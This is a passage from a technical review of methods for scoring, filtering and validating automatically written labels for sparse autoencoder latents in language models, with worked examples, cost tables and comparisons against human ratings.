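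A label can pass fuzzing if it names the right kind of token but not the context. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 for fuzzing because the scorer could match the marked "is" to the label. It scored only 0.43 for detection, below chance, because linking verbs are very common and the label doesn't specify which sentences activate the latent.

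Fuzzing is also easier than simulation, where the scorer has to find the active tokens itself. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish a marked link from other marked text, but the label didn't specify which part of the link activates the latent.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal scoring asks the scorer no question at all. It uses a base model, one trained only to continue text, and measures whether the label makes a snippet easier to predict. For a snippet $x$ and a label $z$, Paulo and colleagues compute

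$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the base model gives to the snippet and $\tilde z$ is a fixed stand-in label, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term removes the effect of how predictable the snippet is anyway. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2 means that the real label makes the snippet about seven times as probable. This difference should be larger for activating snippets than for others, and the score is the AUROC for separating the two groups by it.

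This method probably undervalues accurate labels for very common words. The label "the word 'of'" might describe a latent perfectly, but a base model can predict "of" in ordinary English with or without the label. The method could also give a high score to a label for a subject that often appears alongside the latent's real trigger, since knowing the subject makes many words in the snippet easier to predict.

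Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the query and each snippet into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them is the prediction. The score is again an AUROC. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better scores.

Embedding similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so embedding scores are a poor measure of labels about grammar. One latent responds to the word "plus", as in "plus installation and construction costs". Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of only 0.43, because sentences containing "plus" are not similar to a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, had an embedding score of 0.74 because most of the activating snippets mentioned motion, but its simulation score was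 only 0.04. In one snippet, the scorer marked "waited" and missed the real activation, in "to close down".

### Rubric ratings and purity

A yes/no answer can't show that a snippet fits a label only loosely. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, instead have a model rate each snippet 0 if the label's concept is absent, 1 if it is partly or vaguely present and 2 if it is clearly present. The prompt asks for the lower rating when in doubt. They then discard every snippet rated 1 and treat the rest as a yes/no classification. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free text, uses the same ratings and also discards snippets rated 1.

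The middle rating is the hardest to give consistently. GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of snippets that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79 per cent of those it rated 2, but only 45 per cent of those it rated 1. But discarding the snippets rated 1 would remove more than half of those with any trace of the concept, since GPT-4o rated about 25,000 snippets 1 and about 20,000 snippets 2. Errors in a slightly wrong label would also probably appear in these borderline snippets.

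Puri and colleagues compute two numbers from the remaining ratings. Responsiveness is $|2A-1|$, where $A$ is the probability that a snippet rated 2 activates the latent more strongly than one rated 0. Purity is the average precision. To compute it, one ranks the snippets by activation and moves down the list:

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ snippets that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept snippets that appear in the first $j$. For example, if four snippets ordered from strongest to weakest activation have the ratings 2, 0, 2 and 0, the first contributes ½ × 1 and the third contributes ½ × ⅔, so purity is about 0.83. Random ranking gives a purity roughly equal to the share of concept snippets in the sample, not 0.5, so values from samples with different shares are hard to compare.

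Purity uses the latent's activity to predict whether the label fits, the reverse of detection, which uses the label to predict the activity. Purity is therefore good at exposing labels that are too narrow. If a latent responds to two unrelated things and its label mentions only one, the other will also appear among the strongest activations and lower the purity. Simulation often misses this problem. In one published set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, Puri and colleagues found many with high simulation scores and low purity. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had worse purity than the sample as a whole.

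Purity can miss a label that is too broad. Puri and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The label scored high on purity and responsiveness but failed on clarity. To measure clarity, the researchers have a model write new text that fits the label, then check whether this text activates the latent more than random text does. Text about belts in general did not activate this latent more than random text. Clarity can in turn miss a label that is too narrow, because the model only writes text that fits the label. If the label were "stop" after "don't", the test would not show that the latent also activates on "can't stop".

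Other rubrics cover the label's wording. To choose training labels for their verbalizer, Meng and colleagues first had a judge model check whether the label fitted each activating example. A second prompt told the judge to reject latents whose marked tokens had unrelated meanings, not to reward labels that described only the subject of the sentence, and to be wary of vague terms such as "things" or "important words". The last instruction is necessary because a vague label fits every activating example, and the judge has no non-activating examples to test it against.

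### What the scores cost and how well they agree

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents with 100 snippets each, at the prices of the time:

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
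| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation obtains the predictions for a whole snippet in one pass, but it needs the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which providers of closed models generally do not share. Without them, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token, at about 30 times the cost of detection or fuzzing. The difference in cost may be even larger, because simulation scores were higher with Claude than with Llama, while detection and fuzzing scores were similar, which suggests that simulation needs the more expensive model. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 latents.

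Even the cheap yes/no scores cost far more than the labels. Detection with the same Llama model costs 0.02 cents per label, almost 30 times as much as writing the label.

They also compared the scores of 800 labels for a Gemma 2 SAE. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
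| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores agree because both depend on the snippet as a whole, and detection is closer to them than to simulation. A label can therefore rank very differently on a token-level score and a snippet-level score, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing came closest to human ratings. All five scores concern where a latent fires, but Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, which concerns the latent's effect on the model's output.

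Fuzzing and detection scores may not agree consistently. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments on GPT-2, the two were uncorrelated for labels written from random samples of activating examples. Even high agreement would not prove the scores right, because the methods could all give high scores to the same bad labels if their non-activating snippets are too easy to rule out.

### Rare latents and equal-sized test sets

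Most test sets contain a much higher proportion of activating snippets than ordinary text does. Suppose a scorer, given a label, accepts 8 of 10 activating snippets and 1 of 10 non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, and 8 of the 9 snippets it accepts are real activations. Now suppose the latent fires on one snippet in 10,000 and the scorer judges a million snippets with the same error rates. It accepts 80 of the 100 activating snippets and 99,990 of the 999,900 others, so only about 0.08 per cent of the snippets it accepts are real activations.

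The score of 0.85 is useful for comparing two labels on the same test. But for half of the snippets the scorer accepts to actually activate the latent, it could wrongly accept only about one in 12,500 non-activating snippets.

Ten negatives are too few to measure a rate anywhere near that low, because a scorer that wrongly accepts one random snippet in five would still get all ten right about a tenth of the time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses ten activating and ten random snippets per latent for detection, and even the 100 negatives that Paulo and colleagues use are far too few. Some false alarms would also come from the scorer's mistakes rather than the label's faults, and more negatives alone would not separate the two.

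Oikarinen and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond small samples. Suppose a label covers every activating snippet of this latent and an equal number of others. Half the snippets it covers don't activate the latent, but they make up only about one in 10,000 of all non-activating snippets, so balanced accuracy over the whole corpus falls from 1 to 0.99995. In their test with doubled labels, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 per cent of real units, and AUROC for 59 per cent. F1, which combines precision and recall as $2pr/(p+r)$, fell for 99.8 per cent.

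*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 because average accuracy can mislead when latents are inactive far more often than active. But F1 only helps if the test has the real proportions of active and inactive snippets. In the illustration above, F1 is 0.84 on the 20 test snippets and about 0.002 on the million. Weighting the active and inactive snippets by how often the latent fires can correct for this, but the result is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

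### Harder non-activating examples

A label that covers twice as much as it should would almost certainly pass a test with 100 random negatives, because on average only one such test in 100 would include a snippet that the label wrongly covers. Researchers therefore look for negatives where mistakes are more likely, often using similar latents to find them.

In 2024, EleutherAI tested labels against counterexamples taken from neighbouring latents, which it found using the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Similar latents often fire together, so a snippet that activates a neighbour may also activate the latent under test, and EleutherAI's method did not fully account for this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses only snippets where the neighbour fires and the latent under test does not. It takes up to 50 of these per latent, along with 50 random negatives, and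 reports a separate AUROC for each kind.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses a separate discrimination score to compare a latent with its neighbours, the latents that fire on most of the same text. A judge sees pairs of snippets, one for the latent and one for a neighbour, and rates how well each fits the latent's label. The score is the share of pairs in which the latent's own snippet gets the higher rating. If a dictionary has many latents about history, the label "historical texts" could pass detection for all of them but would do no better than chance on the discrimination score.

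The same paper also proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label, which needs no new judgements. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.18 if five latents share the label. This correction is crude because it penalises an accurate label just as much when the five latents really are duplicates.

Testing a label on hard negatives can show whether it describes a specific latent or just the group that latent belongs to. The scores are not estimates of precision, because the negatives come from a small and unusually confusing part of the corpus, and the error rate there is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary text.

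### Scoring on the snippets used to write the label

Even with well-chosen negatives, a label's score is too high if the activating snippets are the ones the explainer was given. The explainer bases the label on what its examples have in common, and with a few dozen snippets some of that will be coincidence. If several happen to come from sports reports, the label may mention sports. Because the mistake fits those snippets, it would lower the score only on new ones. In the extreme case, a label that just listed the active words from the explainer's examples would score very well on those examples and could be useless on others.

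A well-known evaluation from 2024 has the flaw of scoring labels on the same sequences used to write them. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs and compared them with two other designs, using simulation on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash wrote a label from a list of sequences with their activations, then used the label to predict the activation of every token in those sequences. It did not see the true activations while predicting, but the label was already fitted to them. The paper later describes the result as a measure of how well the model predicts "new activations", although the sequences were not new.

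The comparison between designs may still be valid, since reuse of the sequences gave them all the same advantage. It found only small differences between designs, and much more variation within each one. The correlations are not evidence of how well the labels would predict activations on other text. An SAE with random weights also had an average correlation clearly above zero, which the reuse could partly explain.

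Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and scoring labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* follows this strictly, using one set of articles to write labels and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by snippet, because two snippets from the same article can share names and phrases. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's, so neither scores its own wording.

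In a recent paper, Van der Ben and colleagues describe their scoring snippets as held out, but the positives they use for detection appear to be the same snippets they give the explainer. The explainer sees the ten strongest activating examples in their standard setup, and the detection positives are also the top ten.

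## How noisy and redundant latents are removed

Most projects that rely on SAE labels keep only part of the dictionary. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of concepts for controlling a language model, starting from an SAE for Gemma 3 with 65,536 latents. Filtering for frequency and quality left 16,261 latents. They grouped latents with similar labels into 2,074 units, and the final vocabulary for their larger model has 844 units covering 7,208 latents, about one in nine of the original set.

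A published dictionary may also have gaps before its users filter it. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's Llama SAE. They suggest the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire removed many latents about harmful content. If so, the missing latents were not noise, and anyone searching the labels for harmful content will not find them.

### Where noise and duplicates come from

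SAE training does not require one latent per concept. In feature splitting, several latents share what looks like a single concept, as when one base64 latent became three in a larger dictionary. A split can be useful if each part has a distinct meaning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incoherent splitting" for splits with arbitrary boundaries. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one latent fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own latent. Both labels are accurate, so someone has to compare them to notice the problem.

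In feature absorption, a closely related problem, a latent seems to track a general concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where a more specific latent fires instead. The sparsity constraint encourages this because, if the specific latent's direction already includes what the general one would have added, the SAE can rebuild the activation vector with one active latent instead of two. The general latent therefore does not fire on some text that fits its label.

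*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes another source of duplicates, feature sharding, in which latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next token more likely by a similar amount.

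Other latents respond to a mix of subjects. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on vectors that each summarise a whole sentence. One of its latents fires on Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. These examples share a word, but many latents have activating examples with no visible connection.

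### Frequency limits

Frequency is a sensible first filter because it needs no labels. It removes dead latents and those that activate too rarely to supply enough examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) keeps a latent only if it yields at least 15 activating samples from 2 million tokens and at least 90 per cent of its examples still activate it after shortening. Together, these rules excluded an average of 35 per cent of latents in a group of SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, they excluded 51 per cent at a width of 65,000 and 79 per cent at a width of 1 million. The paper acknowledges that this filtering may favour simpler latents. Its findings for the widest SAE cover only about a fifth of the dictionary.

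Some studies set a minimum activation strength instead. Van der Ben and colleagues count a latent as active if its maximum activation exceeds 0.1 in Pythia-160M or 100 in Apertus-8B, so such thresholds don't carry over from one model to another.

Dense latents fire on a large share of all tokens, commonly more than 10 per cent. Castillo and colleagues drop any latent that fires in more than half of all text segments, as well as any that fires in fewer than 0.001 per cent of them. Their segments are 128 tokens long, so a latent that fired on random tokens would reach the upper limit by firing on only about 0.5 per cent of them. A latent whose activations cluster in a few passages could fire on many more tokens and still pass.

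*FaithfulSAE* (2025) feeds the model random sequences of tokens and counts a latent as "fake" if it fires on more than a set share of them. Such a latent is unlikely to be tracking a topic, though it could be tracking something else, such as a token's position in the text.

### Minimum scores and coherence checks

The next filter removes latents whose labels score badly. Kim and colleagues average a latent's label scores and by default reject averages below 0.35. Guessing would give about 0.5 on each of these scores, so a latent can pass with a label no better than chance. A higher threshold would be safer, but the exact cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and changing only the pipeline can change which latents rank highest.

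Meng and colleagues apply a stricter, two-stage filter to the training labels for their verbalizer. Their judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks whether the label fits each example and also gives two ratings from 1 to 5. One rates how consistently the most active tokens play the same role across the examples, regardless of the label, and the other rates how specific the label is. Latents that pass the first stage go through a second, which uses fewer examples and higher thresholds.

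| Standard | Examples | Minimum consistency | Minimum specificity | Examples the label must fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Up to 12 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Second stage, for training | Up to 8 | 4 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Second stage, strict test sets | Up to 8 | 5 | 5 | 87.5% |

To reach 87.5 per cent, a label must fit at least seven of the eight examples. Meng and colleagues read 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound.

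The researchers had good reason to make the filter strict. Before building it, they read the top activating examples of 200 random latents from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and saw no coherent pattern in 155 of them. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 and wrong for 22. The filter's results for the same SAE are consistent with this. It left too few labels for a training set of 24,000, so at most about a tenth of the 262,000 latents passed.

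Even with a perfect scorer, a score threshold would reject the 22 coherent latents with wrong labels along with the 155 incoherent ones, and so discard nearly half of the latents worth keeping. It would be better to relabel those 22. The ratings that Meng and colleagues collect could identify them, since high consistency with a poor fit points to a bad label on a good latent. Meng and colleagues did not need to recover such latents, because they wanted reliable training pairs rather than a complete dictionary.

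One way to catch incoherent latents with less compute is to let the explainer leave them unlabelled. In the standard method, the explainer must give a label even when there is no pattern, so it can easily settle on something vague. Shin and Kim instruct GPT-4o mini to check first whether the sentences that activate a latent most strongly have a clear connection. If they don't, it must answer "Unlabelable" and class the latent as noise or polysemantic. GPT-4o mini found coherent labels for most of the latents it was given. This doesn't show that the check works, since a model that tends to find patterns where there are none would also label most latents. The check also covers only the strongest examples, so it will miss a latent whose weaker activations are about something else.

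### Labels about grammar and formatting

Some filters remove latents that work well but are irrelevant to the task. When Jiang and colleagues look for surprising correlations in a collection of texts, they use a language model to screen out latents whose labels concern grammar or formatting. Otherwise, many of the correlations they find could be about punctuation.

Whether such latents are noise depends on the user's purpose. Meng and colleagues want a full range of latents, so they instruct their judge not to reject punctuation, code or function words if the same specific role recurs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used latents to check data for a classifier of harmful requests. A latent for question marks, which a formatting filter would have removed, was one of the best at telling the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. This exposed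 a flaw in the data, since only the harmless set contained questions.

The filter also depends on the labels being right. It might well remove the latent about returning or reversing as grammatical, because that latent's label began with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement".

### Dropping or merging near-duplicates

Researchers find redundant latents by comparing either their decoder directions or their labels. Zhang and Wang treat two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds 0.7. Kim and colleagues use a lower threshold, 0.40, because they only use it to select pairs for a person to inspect.

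Shin and Kim filter latents by decoder similarity before labelling, to avoid labelling redundant ones. They keep a latent if its average similarity to the others is low enough, but an average is a poor way to find duplicates. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, an exact copy of a latent raises its average similarity by less than 0.0001, so both would probably pass the filter. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour would avoid this problem.

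Two latents with very similar decoder directions can't always replace each other. In 21.5 per cent of such pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, the two latents fire at largely separate places in the text. In another 15.3 per cent, one latent fires almost only where the other does. The latents for "the" and for possessives may be interchangeable for steering a model, but someone searching a corpus for possessives would miss them if the possessive latent had been dropped.

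Merging is therefore often safer than dropping. Castillo and colleagues turn each label into a vector, group near-synonyms, and then group related clusters. If $G$ is the set of latents in a unit and $u_n$ is the strongest activation of latent $n$ anywhere in a segment, the unit's activation is

$$z=\max_{n\in G} u_n$$

A merged unit is active whenever any of its latents is active. Merging can therefore repair a split or an absorption. For example, a unit that contained both the "sta" latent and the "state" latent would cover every word beginning with "sta". But a wrong label can put a latent in the wrong unit, which will then fire on unrelated text. Large units also fire often, so Castillo and colleagues choose the units that best cover the corpus while allowing at most 100 to be active in a segment. This removes the most generic units.

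Grouping latents by label will give different results from grouping them by direction. Zhang and Wang found that pairs of latents with more similar directions tend to have more similar labels, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.42.

To find correlations, Jiang and colleagues filter pairs of latents rather than single ones. They keep pairs that occur together much more often than chance predicts but whose labels have a similarity below 0.2. This removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Two latents for the same thing could still pass if one has a bad label, and their correlation would then look like a discovery.

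When comparing datasets, Jiang and colleagues use the language model that summarises the relabelled latents to merge redundant ones as well. Because the model is given documents as well as labels, it can identify overlapping latents even when their labels are worded differently. It must also list the latents behind each difference so that a reader can check them. The merging applies only to the comparison being made and does not change the dictionary.

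### Telling bad latents from bad labels

A bad score can be the fault of either the latent or its label. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interface that helps people decide which is at fault, and tested it on all 16,384 latents of the Gemma 2 9B SAE. For each latent, the user sees activating examples from four bands of activation strength and labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label comes with its fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

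Users first compare latents with similar decoder directions and set aside incoherent splits. For each remaining latent, they look for a pattern in the examples and judge whether the labels capture it. Examples with no common pattern point to a failure of the SAE, which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation. If the examples share a pattern that the labels don't capture, the failure is in the explainers. They may have missed syntax, such as a shared word beginning, or context, such as a topic or tone.

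Three interpretability researchers each made between 138 and 168 judgements about latents in about two hours. A classifier trained on each person's judgements then sorted the rest of the dictionary.

| Category | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
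| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |

In all three columns, noisy latents make up 43 to 46 per cent of the dictionary and outnumber the explainers' failures by at least five to one. If this is right, better prompts would fix few of the failures. This would also help explain why replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed the scores in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

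The counts for the smaller categories are much less certain. Those for missed syntax range from 70 to 1,187, and each classifier had only two or three examples of missed context to learn from. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 latents that one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five categories, the researchers' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29. That is partly because the system had picked many ambiguous latents for people to inspect, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been.

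In the same check, the default score thresholds, used without human review, wrongly accepted 58 per cent of the noisy latents as well explained. The three researchers and their classifiers correctly identified 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy latents but only 55 to 75 per cent of the well-explained ones, and they discarded more good latents than the automatic filter did.

One researcher nearly discarded a good latent this way. The explainers agreed on the label "missing", but the researcher saw few examples that matched it and marked the labels as inadequate. Looking more closely, the researcher found phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words.

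Meng and colleagues checked latents by hand and found that nearly half of the coherent ones had a wrong label, compared with between 9 and 16 per cent in the DECODE results. The SAEs differ, and Kim and colleagues used three explainers, which gives more chances of a good label. But both checks found many latents that no explainer could describe well, and they suggest that a low score is not enough reason to discard a latent.

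### Frequent latents and misleading averages

Researchers often judge a dictionary by the average label score of a random sample of its latents. This gives a latent that fires on one token in a million the same weight as one that fires on one token in ten. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE. A few thousand of its latents, one for each dimension of the activation vector, do all the reconstruction and are uninterpretable. The rest fire on specific pairs of words and are easy to label, but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. If there are enough of these word-pair latents, the average score is excellent.

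Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the label score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. Suppose 5,000 unreadable latents fire on every token and score 0, while 60,000 word-pair latents each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 1. The ordinary average is 0.92, but the weighted average is about 0.0001. The weighted average is closer to what someone would experience on picking a random text and reading the labels of its active latents. For someone who searches a corpus for one rare concept, the ordinary average may be more relevant.

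In real SAEs, the difference is much smaller but goes in the same direction. Smith and colleagues found that label scores fell as frequency rose at every sparsity level they examined. Zhang and Wang studied the question in more than 600 SAEs, as part of a proposal for what a dictionary should be: a set of "atomic interpretable units", with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent. They rank latents by dominance, the share of the total activation that a latent contributes on an input $x$:

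$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

averaged over inputs. Dominance can be very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent latents supply 7.8 per cent of the activation, and in some they supply more than 30 per cent.

To test the labels, Zhang and Wang gave a model each label with three snippets of low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the snippets by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked them correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap was small, and only 65 per cent of the SAEs showed it. It was 5 to 6 points for the TopK and BatchTopK designs, while JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. The lower score alone doesn't show that dominant latents mix concepts, because they could instead be harder to describe. But Zhang and Wang found a similar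 pattern in SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they could check latents against known concepts without a language model.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average active latent. Removing duplicates at random, or checking a uniform sample, would therefore tend to miss the part of the dictionary where duplicates matter most.

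### Are dense latents noise?

One response to frequent, unreadable latents is to prevent them during training. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average frequency, so one latent that fires on 20 per cent of tokens and another that never fires receive the same total penalty as two that fire on 10 per cent each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which penalises the first pair more. This largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens, but modestly worsened reconstruction. The frequency-weighted label scores tended to improve.

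Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress, because the penalty may simply break a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as unreadable, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". A commenter on their post objected that dense latents might represent something that really is present on most tokens. In that case, splitting them would make the dictionary less faithful to the model, even if the scores improved.

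Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this objection in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a new SAE on Gemma 2 2B's activations after removing the directions spanned by an existing SAE's dense latents. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations and are not just an accident of training.

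Many latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A filter that groups latents by high cosine similarity won't group such a pair, because its similarity is close to −1.

Sun and colleagues identified what some dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Near the end of the model, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Most filters would remove all these latents. Short snippets don't show where a token stood in the original text, so the examples given to an explainer would show no pattern for a position latent. The letter latents are recognisable from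 the tokens they promote, which the standard recipe doesn't include in the explainer's input.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Removing the latents' directions shows that the model's activations contain those directions, but not that a person could interpret them.

Some latents may have no fixed meaning to label. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents track whichever idea is current in the text. If they are right, a label written from one text would be wrong for the next, even though the latent has the same function in both.

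## Comparisons with human labels and human judgement

Researchers usually validate automated labels and scores by comparing them with people's. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a language model as an evaluator only if its judgements correlate strongly with people's. These comparisons can answer at least three questions: whether machine-written labels score as well as human-written ones, whether people prefer the labels that get high automated scores, and whether people can see any pattern in a latent's activating examples. The answers can differ because a latent can have a bad label even when its examples show a clear pattern.

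### Labels written by people

In 2023, OpenAI had contractors write explanations of GPT-2 neurons and concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at simulation, according to Atkinson and Feucht. These results are mainly of historical interest, because they concern neurons, which are often polysemantic, and a model that is now several generations old.

Atkinson and Feucht also describe two early results in which machine-written descriptions did better than human ones. In one, explanations from a method called SASC scored higher than people's explanations for directions inside BERT, an older language model. However, SASC used the same helper model to write the explanations and to generate the text for testing them, so the test may have favoured that model's wording. In the other, MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on neurons in vision models, described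 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

Paulo and colleagues made the most direct comparison for SAE latents. They scored human-written labels for 100 latents alongside labels from their usual explainers. The table shows the median scores.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
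|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that labels from the two stronger models score about as well as human-written labels. That is true for fuzzing and detection, and EleutherAI had reached the same conclusion in an earlier, smaller comparison. But for simulation, human-written labels scored 0.06 or 0.07 higher, about twice the difference between the two Llama models. The middle half of the human-written labels scored between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for both stronger models.

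A possible reason is that people were better at specifying which token activates the latent, which matters more in simulation than in fuzzing. This result gives some reason to doubt that machine labels have caught up, but 100 latents are too few to prove that they haven't. Equal scores on the easier tests also don't show that both kinds of label are good, because a person and a model will both write a poor label for a latent with no clear pattern.

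*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared people with a Gemma model on two latents from image models. The people and Gemma each wrote explanations for the latents, then predicted how strongly these would respond to other images. Gemma's predictions were better, even though it worked from captions. But most of the people had named the same concepts as Gemma, "branches" and "water". They had difficulty predicting responses as numbers on a scale, though seven of the 16 participants did better than Gemma at recognising cases where the latent didn't respond at all. The lower human score is therefore weak evidence of the quality of their labels, because it also depends on how well they made numerical predictions. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by using a model to score every label, whoever wrote it.

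### Human ratings and automated scores

An explanation could help a model predict activations in a way that people can't follow. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked for this in 2023 and found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations.

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE labels with human judgement. People saw a label with a text snippet and rated the label as unrelated to the text, vaguely related to it, present in the text but incomplete, or a description of the tokens' activation. Each label's rating is an average over at least five snippets, and the study covered 81 labels and 700 snippets.

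| Automated score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the fuzzing correlation is 0.55 to 0.79. This includes the values for simulation and detection, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between fuzzing and the bottom two, surprisal and embedding, is more certain, but it may partly reflect the rating scale. The highest rating is about the activation of particular tokens, and surprisal and embedding scores don't use the markings that show which tokens are active.

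The ratings are also a weak test of whether a label is too broad. The highest rating applies only when some tokens in the snippet activate the latent. Someone who saw the label "the word stop" next to "don't stop" could reasonably give it the highest rating, although the latent ignores most other uses of "stop". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds this problem in most human evaluations of neurons, which measure only recall because they test whether a description matches the inputs that activate the neuron most.

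Measuring precision as well is expensive, because people have to judge many inputs that don't activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* does this for vision models, using crowd workers' answers to estimate the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations. On a budget of about $2.20 per description, the best plan was to have three people judge 180 inputs for each neuron, and the expected error in the correlation was still 20 to 25 per cent. At that price, checking a million labels would cost $2.2 million, compared with about $200 for writing them. Studies of SAE labels have therefore used people to validate the automated score on a small sample and relied on the score for the rest.

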